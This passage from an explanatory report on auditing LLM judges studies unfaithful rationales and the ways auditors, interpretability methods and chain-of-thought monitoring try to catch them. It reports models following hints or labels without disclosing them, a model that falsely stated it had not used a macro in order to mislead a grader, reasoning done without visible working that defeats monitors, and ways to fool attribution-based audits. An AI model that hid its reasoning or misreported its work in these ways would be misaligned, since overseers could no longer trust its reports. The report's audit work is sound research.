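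Later models do better on average, but they differ widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79% of hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% of those that told the model it had chosen the hinted answer before.

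These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this experiment, almost twice its 2025 result, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the criterion for acknowledgement was looser. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and the rate for hints attributed to a professor from 54% to 97%.

Young also searched for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A rationale is part of the final answer, so a hospital that stores only the rationale may be discarding the only place where the model mentioned the header. If the vendor makes the judge's working available, it belongs in the record too.

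*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) reports tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written working. The models answered questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint stated that answer, while a complex one gave a rule the model had to use to calculate it. The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always disclosed doing so.

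The proposed explanation is that a model can't do a long calculation in a single pass through its network, so it has to write down the steps, where a reader can see them. This helps people monitor AI agents that carry out difficult plans. It helps much less with verifiers, because a judge needs no calculation to follow a header that names a consultant, and can do so without mentioning it.

Training also affects disclosure. Dhoot and colleagues examined OLMo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. At an early stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and described following the hint instead. After the next stage, which trained it on preferred answers, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to argue toward the hinted answer and present the argument as its own reasoning.

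In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), all 15 open models disclosed a cue's influence less often when the cue came from a tool's output than when it came from the user's message. A judge that looks up chart entries with a search tool would receive any misleading label in those entries through tool output, where disclosure was less frequent.

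### Judges that follow labels

Most of these experiments tested models that answer exam questions, but *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges. Six models from 2024 and 2025 compared pairs of texts and gave a short reason for each choice. Each text carried an invented label, such as "new (2025)" or "old (1950)", and the researchers then swapped the labels. A judge that chose only on quality would pick the same text both times.

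When judging answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when that text was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", but it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on factual questions, and their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5% of cases. Each condition had only 100 pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but a 71-point shift is too large to be noise.

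A rationale can also mention a cue that did not decide the verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes judges, including GPT-5.5, that favour answers with visible citations. Some of their rationales mention the citations even when the judge declares a tie. An auditor who searches rationales for suspicious words will therefore miss some real influences and pursue some false ones. Changing the cue and running the judge again is a better test.

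### Cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn this test into a definition. Let *X* be the texts under review and *C* the cues that should not matter, such as labels. The judge returns a ranking *r* and an explanation *e*. It is *cue-invariant* if two conditions hold:

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*]

The first condition holds if changing the cues, but not the texts, leaves the probability of each ranking unchanged. The second holds if the same change leaves the average of φ unchanged, where φ is a measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording resembles a label. A judge can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might rank the same summary first whatever the label, but include praise for its "expert phrasing" only when the label names an expert.

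The experiment, published in May 2026, used a new collection of 1,000 summaries and five ways of labelling them.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Correct labels stating whether a language model or an older summarising program wrote each text |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Official-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones |

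The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair, so that neither was much better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

Each judge worked under three sets of instructions. The ordinary version asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. A second version told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, is an *evidence-first protocol* with three steps:

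1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It may not give a score or a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now locked. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the locked notes.

The results, as ranges across the five models, were as follows. In the last column, the researchers had padded one summary with redundant text.

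| Instructions | Ties with no labels | Verdicts revised after true labels replaced false ones | Shift towards the padded summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

Asking judges for more reasoning did not help by itself. Judges that went through a list of criteria revised about as many verdicts as ordinary judges, and padding influenced them more. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that such a list gives a judge more chances to reward superficial qualities, for instance by counting length as completeness.

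The evidence-first judges may also have had a low revision rate because they answered "tie" most of the time, and a judge that always answers "tie" never revises its answer. Ties were usually correct for these pairs, but a hospital's judge has to return "pass" or "fail", and the experiment does not show how often judges using this protocol would revise their answers if they could not choose a tie.

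The high revision rate of the ordinary judges is also hard to interpret. In the appendix, Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons with true labels and all 1,000 with swapped labels. Yet it revised 76% of its verdicts when true labels replaced swapped ones. A simple preference for one label cannot produce all three results. Perhaps the correction itself led the model to treat its first answer as wrong. The main text also contradicts the appendix on whether ordinary judges followed the false labels.

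The models are also small, the only task is comparing summaries, and the results have no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell how much they would vary if the study were repeated. Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge that passes every summary with the words "the chart supports this" is cue-invariant, but its explanation misdescribes how it reached its verdict. A judge that passes a test with one label may also still be influenced by another. In the strict sense of faithfulness, cue invariance isn't necessary either, because a judge that follows a label and gives this as its reason has explained itself faithfully.

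### What fixing the evidence first can achieve

For the hospital, an evidence-first judge would copy out the chart entries relevant to each statement before labelling any statement. Software would store these notes so the judge could not change them. In the apixaban case, the note on the dose would quote the admission order. The summary would still pass, because the judge never received the order from day four, but an auditor would have a specific quotation to compare with the chart.

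The order in which a model writes things down does not prove the order in which it decided them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small models at each step of their reasoning on mathematics problems and had them finish from there 50 times. In 61% of the responses from a small reasoning model, the chance of a correct final answer was already above 50% at the first step and stayed above it. A judge could likewise lean towards "pass" because of the header and then collect quotations to support that verdict.

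The hospital could reduce this risk by having one run of the model extract the evidence and a fresh run, shown only the statement and the extracted entries, give the verdict. The header could then affect the verdict only through the choice of entries, which an auditor can check against the chart.

### Using a second model to audit the reasons

Checking reasons by hand is slow, so hospitals may want another model to do it. Mittal and Arike's C²-Faith benchmark, from March 2026, tests whether models can find faults in written reasoning. It uses 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. In one version, a language model replaced a single step with one that looks plausible but does not follow. In another, the researchers deleted 10% to 70% of each solution's middle steps.

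GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini served as judges. When shown one altered step and what came before it, they rejected the step in 83% to 95% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, but it also rejected 30% of correct steps, compared with 10% for o4-mini. Finding the altered step in a whole solution was harder. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of altered solutions but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of solutions that had none.

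The judges were worst at noticing missing steps. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, they still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. The reference scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned while able to see the deleted steps, averaged 2.2. The judges are not the newest models, and each task used a single prompt, so better results are probably possible. But the weakness matters for audits because an unfaithful rationale often contains no false step. The rationale about the pneumonia patient's antibiotic was correct, and its only fault was omitting the header.

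C²-Faith uses the word "faithful" for reasoning whose steps follow and are complete, which is different from reporting what caused an answer. Du and colleagues tested the causal question directly. They define the importance of a step as

importance = chance of reaching the same final answer after the step − chance before it.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model considered rechecking the problem setup, but this step did not change its chance of reaching the correct answer. A similar-looking step that questioned the position of one point raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. LLM judges that read the working could only partly identify the important steps. A specially trained model came close to the best achievable result on solutions with wrong answers, but remained far from it on those with correct answers. A second model would therefore be least useful to an auditor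 who wants to know whether a correct verdict was luck.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) found that a detailed account of checks made a second model less gullible rather than more. The study asked five models to accept or reject another system's recommendations, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service at a budget price. Half were correct, and half broke exactly one requirement. Some came with no account of how the system had reached them, and others came with a short or a detailed one. The most elaborate accounts explicitly claimed that the system had verified the broken requirement. The evidence for each incorrect recommendation included a review that exposed the error.

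Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations whatever account they were given, and they nearly always named the requirement that was broken. But they rejected more correct recommendations when given an account. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Qwen3-Next 80B's rate rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate account, while the rates of two Claude Opus models changed little.

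Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate ability from strictness. If *H* is the share of flawed recommendations an overseer rejects and *F* the share of correct ones it rejects, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the overseer distinguishes good work from bad more clearly. A lower *c* means that it rejects more readily. Between no account and the most elaborate one, *d′* hardly moved, from 2.42 to 2.68, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers had become stricter without becoming much better at telling good from bad.

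In 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, a detailed account would prevent about 7 missed errors but cause about 105 extra wrongful rejections. It is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. A hospital might well accept that trade-off for a wrong dose of a blood thinner, but not for a misspelt ward name.

Naming the restaurant in each review cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds. The hospital could similarly mark every chart entry with its drug, time and patient. Even with the restaurants named, three of the five models rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. These results concern only errors that the overseer could see. A second model given the same 14 chart entries as the hospital's judge would also have lacked the order from day four.

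### Comparing stated assessments with the file

An auditor can compare what the verifier stated with the documents, without determining what caused its decision. In November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb did this for hiring in *Can AI Judge You?*. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known qualifications in each, and gave them to four open models. When they removed the evidence for three required qualifications, the models detected the loss in their item-by-item assessments at rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time.

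Roy and colleagues also tested requests from unauthorized people to change a decision. In 2,191 comparisons, the request demanded the opposite of the model's ordinary decision. The model complied in 93 of them, and each time its justification contained a new fault, such as listing a missing qualification as met. When the decision held, new faults appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. A contradiction between the assessment and the résumé is therefore a useful warning sign, and it is rare when the decision has not changed.

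Their method measures "assessment fidelity", which is whether the stated assessment agrees with the résumé, the rules and the permissions. They say it does not show whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. A model could correctly report that an applicant lacks database experience but have rejected the application for another reason.

They also separate a finding from a waiver. A candidate may reach the shortlist because the résumé shows a required qualification or because an administrator waived the requirement, and the record should show which. In the hospital, "the chart supports this dose" and "the ward doctor accepted this dose" could lead to the same certificate. If the record doesn't distinguish them, an auditor can't tell whether to question the judge or the doctor.

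### Whether an unfaithful rationale is worthless

An unfaithful rationale, which does not report why the verifier returned its verdict, may still be useful to an auditor. Auditors often want to know whether a verdict was right, and for that they need a *justification*, meaning grounds that support the verdict, rather than a *causal explanation* of what produced it. Concluding from the label experiments that auditors should ignore rationales assumes that auditors read them only for a causal explanation.

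People already accept Lean proofs on this basis, without knowing how a model found them. The pneumonia rationale can be checked in a similar way if it names the order it relies on. A pharmacist can open that order, confirm that no later one exists and conclude that the statement about the antibiotic is correct, even though the verifier based its verdict on the header. In the apixaban case, a pharmacist doing the same check would find the order from day four and overturn the verdict. Neither conclusion depends on whether the cited order was the verifier's real reason.

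This defence applies only to reasons that someone can check. A reason such as "The summary is clear and clinically sound" cites nothing in the chart, so if it is also unfaithful, it is worthless to an auditor.

Selective evidence is a more serious difficulty. A judge that has reached "pass" for a bad reason can cite whatever supports it and omit the rest. The rubric limits this problem for a dose, because the latest order determines the correct dose and a pharmacist knows what to search for. For "she recovered well", the judge could quote one positive nursing note and leave out two that raise concerns. An auditor who checked the quotation would find it accurate but would not learn whether the statement is justified. The auditor also has to search for contrary evidence, and the C²-Faith results suggest that a second model may not notice what is missing.

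Each justification also covers only one verdict. Suppose 100 summaries carry the consultant's header, the judge passes them all because of it, and 97 are correct. An auditor who checks every rationale against the chart will find the three bad certificates but won't learn that the judge relied on the header. An auditor who checks a random ten has a 73% chance of finding nothing wrong.

### Which audit questions need a cause

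| Question | What answers it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Was the dose correct? | Justification | The cited order and any later ones |
| Should the hospital withdraw the certificate? | Justification | The whole summary, compared with the chart |
| Why did the wrong dose pass? | Causal explanation | The recorded inputs, and new runs with one input changed |
| Which other summaries are suspect? | Causal explanation | Summaries that share the cause |
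| Did an irrelevant label affect the verdict? | Causal explanation | Runs with the label removed or swapped |
| Did someone waive a requirement? | Neither | The log of approvals |

A true justification can mislead when a model treats applicants unequally. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant, the stated reason is that the applicant lacks a required database skill, and the résumé confirms this. If the model shortlists other applicants who lack the same skill, the stated reason is true but does not explain why this applicant was rejected and the others were not. To detect this, an auditor has to compare applicants, or change one detail of the application and run the model again.

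The same method can show why the judge passed the summary in the apixaban case. The auditor runs the judge 20 times on the original 14 chart entries and 20 times with the order from day four added, because a single run might differ by chance. If the judge passes the summary every time without the order and fails it every time with the order, the missing entry explains the pass. If it passes the summary every time in both sets of runs, it also ignores newer orders, and the vendor and the hospital each have a fault to repair.

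These tests need a working copy of the judge, and they check only causes that someone has already thought of. For example, researchers would remove a header only if they suspected that it affected the judge's decision. This is partly why they also look for causes in a model's internal activity.

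## Explaining a verdict from inside the model

An engineer who has the judge's weights can record every number the judge computes while it processes a summary, change some of those numbers and see whether the verdict changes. An engineer who has only a written rationale can't do this. Even with the weights, though, the engineer has to know which of the billions of numbers to examine. An older family of methods avoids that problem by studying only how a model's output depends on its inputs.

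### One verdict with two main reasons

*Feature attribution* divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The analyst picks a reference case, called the *baseline*, then switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and records how much each switch changes the score. An input's effect can depend on the order of switching, so its Shapley value is its average effect over all orders.

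Suppose a simple hospital program counts the statements in a summary that cite no chart entry (*u*) and the drugs that doctors changed during the stay (*m*). Its score is *u* × *m*, and it rejects any summary that scores 10 or more. One summary has 3 uncited statements and 4 changed drugs, so it scores 12 and fails. If the baseline values are *u*₀ and *m*₀, the share due to uncited statements is

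φ_u = ½ [(3*m*₀ − *u*₀*m*₀) + (3 × 4 − *u*₀ × 4)]

The average summary in the whole hospital has 2 uncited statements and 1 changed drug, which gives ½ [(3 − 2) + (12 − 8)] = 2.5. The first difference is the effect of switching *u* before *m*, and the second is the effect of switching it after *m*. On the geriatric ward, the average summary has 1 uncited statement and 3 changed drugs.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Due to uncited statements | Due to changed drugs |
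|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital average | 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Geriatric ward average | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The summary failed mainly because of the changed drugs when compared with the hospital baseline, but mainly because of the uncited statements when compared with the ward baseline. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the score is 12 instead of 2, and the second explains why it is 12 instead of 3. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore influences which reason comes first, so an explanation is incomplete if it doesn't state the baseline.

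Neither row shows the ward doctor what to do. The doctor can't undo the drug changes but can lower the score to 2 × 4 = 8 by adding one citation, and the summary then passes.

### What attribution can fail to reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that feature attributions can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves, for instance whether it relies on an irrelevant feature or what a person could change to get a different result. The proof covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, and *linear*, meaning that if one model's score is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity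 along a path from the baseline to the input, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Even with only one input, an attribution may not show which change would raise the score. Suppose a score depends only on a summary's length, and is 0 for an empty page and 10 for the current ten-line summary. Completeness forces the attribution for length to be 10, whether the score rose steadily with length or climbed to 15 at eight lines and then fell back to 10. But a doctor who wants a higher score should lengthen the summary in the first case and shorten it in the second.

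Running the model on nine lines and on eleven would answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that once an auditor has defined what to ask, simply evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. Their theorem shows that attribution can fail, not that it fails for every model, but an auditor who has only the attributions can't tell whether it has failed for the model being audited.

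*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model's owner can also make attribution fail on purpose. LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP also relies on altered copies. These copies often combine values that never occur together in real data, so a second program can learn to recognise them. The owner can then apply a discriminatory rule to real cases and a harmless rule to anything that looks like an altered copy, so that the explanation describes the harmless rule.

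The same trick could work against any audit that alters the inputs. If an auditor blanks out random words, the judge receives texts that no ward staff would write, and its owner could have prepared for them. A real summary with "5 mg" changed to "2.5 mg" is much harder to recognise as a test.

### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that a user who receives a single explanation from a remote AI service cannot rely on it to reveal that the service is lying about its reasons. They compare the service to a club bouncer who turns a guest away and gives an untrue reason. They also construct an attack that hides discriminatory features from the user.

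Many different rules give the same verdict on any one case. Suppose a company's model rejects every job applicant over 50. It rejects a 58-year-old woman who has no driving licence, and the company tells her that the job requires one. The stated rule would also reject her, and she knows she has no licence, so nothing in her own case contradicts the explanation. To show that the explanation is false, she would need a second case on which the two rules disagree, such as a 30-year-old without a licence whom the company shortlisted.

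The apixaban patient's daughter also has only one case. If the vendor told her that the judge passed the summary because the admission order listed 5 mg, she could confirm that the order existed but not that it affected the verdict. An auditor with access to the model could test whether it did. The problem arises only when a provider is willing to mislead, but anyone investigating an injury has to allow for that, because the vendor's liability may depend on why the judge passed the summary.

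### Extracted passages and expert readers

Some methods pick out the passages in a long document on which an AI judge's decision supposedly rests. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two such methods on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. MaRC searches for a mask that hides as much of the text as possible while preserving the prediction. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

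A legal expert read the passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. Seven of the ten sets from MaRC and nine of the ten from ISR failed both tests. Many of the passages were fragments such as "in moscow . 9 . on 10". A second expert, who had picked passages from the same cases by hand, mostly chose whole paragraphs.

MaRC nevertheless did well on automatic tests of faithfulness. *Sufficiency* measures how well the model maintains its confidence when given only the extracted passages, and *comprehensiveness* measures how much confidence it loses when they are removed. Higher is better on both scales. MaRC scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen text.

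The model may have relied on scraps, in which case the method correctly exposed a bad verifier. Or the scraps may have influenced the model only because a text with most of its words hidden is unlike its normal input. The study can't show which explanation is right. In a further test, which retrains the model after removing the supposedly important words, ISR ranked above MaRC, but neither ranked first. The result rests on only ten cases and one expert's judgment, and the classifier is much older than today's LLM judges. The study does show that a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a professional can use the explanation.

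### What probes can find

Newer methods work on a model's *activations*. A language model processes text in layers, and its activations are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these lists, such as which of two answers people prefer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, applied probes to judges with downloadable weights. One test used pairs of answers in which the superficially better answer is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, less than chance, even after averaging over both orders of presentation. Probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, but this overstates how well they detect quality, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence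 of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges had usable information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

The hospital's judge works differently because it checks one summary at a time against a rubric. On two tasks of that kind, Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage in reading the activations. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), however, reports a more favourable result for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two families of open models that scored summaries on set criteria. Probes trained on experts' ratings usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the task, so a hospital would have to measure it on discharge summaries.

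A probe can show that information was present, but not that it produced the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that one can decode the information from the judge's activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two but not the third.

Suppose the hospital's index had worked and the judge had received both apixaban orders, but still passed the 5 mg dose. Engineers could train a probe on other summaries to detect whether a newer order contradicts a stated dose. If the probe found no signal, the judge may never have connected the two orders, or may have done so in a form the probe couldn't detect. If it found a clear signal, the judge had connected them, but this had no effect on the verdict. The probe's result would count as evidence about this summary only if its error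 rate were known for summaries it had not seen in training. Even then, it would narrow the search for the fault without identifying the cause.

### Changing the activations

To establish a cause, researchers intervene. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run of a model into another. Take the pneumonia summary that passed only because its header read "Reviewed by consultant". An engineer would proceed as follows:

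1. Run the judge on the original summary, which passes.
2. Replace the header with neutral words of the same length, so that later tokens keep their positions. Run the judge again, which now fails the summary, and save the activations.
3. Run the original summary once more, but at one layer and position insert the saved activations from the second run.
4. Repeat this for other layers and positions, and note where the verdict changes to "fail".

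If inserting a change at some place in the model changes the verdict, that place carries some of the header's influence on this particular verdict. The engineer also needs a control, such as inserting random changes of the same size, because a large enough change can alter almost any verdict.

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 judges and found that patches typically first changed the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, but their tools could not read the verdict directly from the activations until 91%. When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, in the last tenth of the network. Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared the components that an attribution method marked as important with those whose removal changed the verdict. The correlation was only 0.31, so an engineer who relied on attribution would often repair the wrong part.

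*Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used it to study irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful or a statement that the answer had been "carefully revised". In three open models, they compared activations with and without each cue and estimated the direction *v* in which the cue shifted them. They then changed the activations *h* at one layer to

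*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α gave answers without the cue the biased score, and a negative α returned answers with the cue to roughly their original score. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

This shows that the direction can control the score, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that cues normally affect the judge through it, or only through it. So if an engineer pushes the judge towards strictness and the pneumonia summary fails, leniency may still not have caused the original pass. Patching gives better evidence because it inserts only the difference that the header made.

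But if the auditor already suspects a particular cue, the second step of the procedure is enough, and it needs no access to activations. Internal methods are more useful for locating a fault so that it can be repaired, and for searching past decisions. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the bias directions and applied it to three benchmarks it had not been trained on. Given one judgement that a cue had distorted and one that it had not, the predictor ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a predictor that used only the text. A hospital could use such a tool to choose which old certificates to check first, but not to withdraw any automatically.

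Researchers have also looked inside reward models, which score texts so that developers can train other models on the scores. *SAFER* (2025) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers labelled features by examining the texts that activate them, then tested those labelled safety-related by using them to corrupt or clean the reward model's training data. These tests provide evidence about what the model learned in general. Explaining one score would require switching off the feature for that text and checking whether the score changed.

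### Translating activations into text

Labelled features still leave an auditor with a list of fragments to interpret. A tool from Anthropic produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives one list of activations and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

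FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. The measure doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The developers kept the descriptions readable by starting the training from ordinary text summaries and penalising large departures from that style.

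One of their cases closely resembles a verifier that disregards evidence. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. A separate method, which traces the influence of individual features, supported this account. A judge that searches a chart could likewise settle on a verdict before the search results arrive, and its rationale might still cite them.

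The tool has also revealed reasoning about verifiers. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts for repeated code), but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. According to the tool's descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whatever would grade the work, though the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could measure this only for claims about the input, which can be compared with the text. An auditor with the file would notice if a description of the hospital's judge mentioned a 2.5 mg order that the judge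 never received, but would have no text to compare with a claim that the judge had relied on the consultant's header.

A claim of that sort is a hypothesis until an auditor tests it, which they can do by editing the description and checking the effect. The second model converts the original and edited descriptions back into numbers, and the auditor uses the difference between them as a steering direction. In a rhyming task, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making related edits altered the rhyme as intended about half the time. In the pneumonia case, the auditor would change the description so that the header named nobody. The claim about the header would be well supported if it recurred across tokens, if the edit turned the pass into a fail while random changes did not, and if removing the real header had the same effect.

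### Reasoning that leaves no text

Interest in these tools has grown because models need to write down less of their reasoning. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down its working, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind it by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

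For verifiers, this undermines the reassuring finding that most models rarely follow complicated hints without disclosing them. As models do longer calculations without writing them out, fewer hints will count as complicated. Comparing 31 statements with 14 chart entries is different from competition mathematics, but a judge may soon be able to do it without visible working, if it can't already.

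In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction to keep reasoning visible, because it is a basic goal of model development.

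Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative about its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards this. The stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped in models without that problem. However, reasoning can predict a verdict well without having caused it.

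Partly for these reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from aiming mainly at a full account of how neural networks work to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026) describes the change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The reasons include the growth of unwritten reasoning and the need to investigate AI systems after they misbehave, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the field's leading groups have therefore moved away from the complete explanation that an auditor would ideally want.

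### Verifiers that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start, instead of using black-box models and trying to explain them afterwards. An explanation that agreed with a black box in every case could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its reader usually doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. For data in meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, short lists of rules often do about as well as complex models.

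The program that multiplies uncited statements by changed drugs is interpretable in this sense. Its Shapley values depend on the baseline, but nobody needs them, because the ward doctor can read the formula and work out what would pass. The doctor can also directly read a program that compares each dose with the latest order.

The usual reply is that such models can't make judgments about open-ended text, such as whether a nurse's notes support "she recovered well". As a middle way, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built into it, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. Haldar and colleagues' probes used only a few dozen features each and performed about as well as probes on all the activations, which gives some reason to think that a reward model like this need not lose much accuracy.

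Only the last step of such a model is easy to read, though. A large network still determines how strongly each feature responds to a text, and people name the features based on examples. A feature labelled "consistent with the chart" might actually respond to confident medical language. Rudin's argument is therefore convincing for the parts of a summary that can be recorded as table columns. For the rest, the hospital can use either a model it can't fully explain or a clinician whose reasoning it can't inspect.

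### What an outside auditor can reach

Probes, patches and translations of activations require the model's weights or a way to run code inside the model. A hospital that buys verdicts over the internet has neither, so its auditor receives only text.

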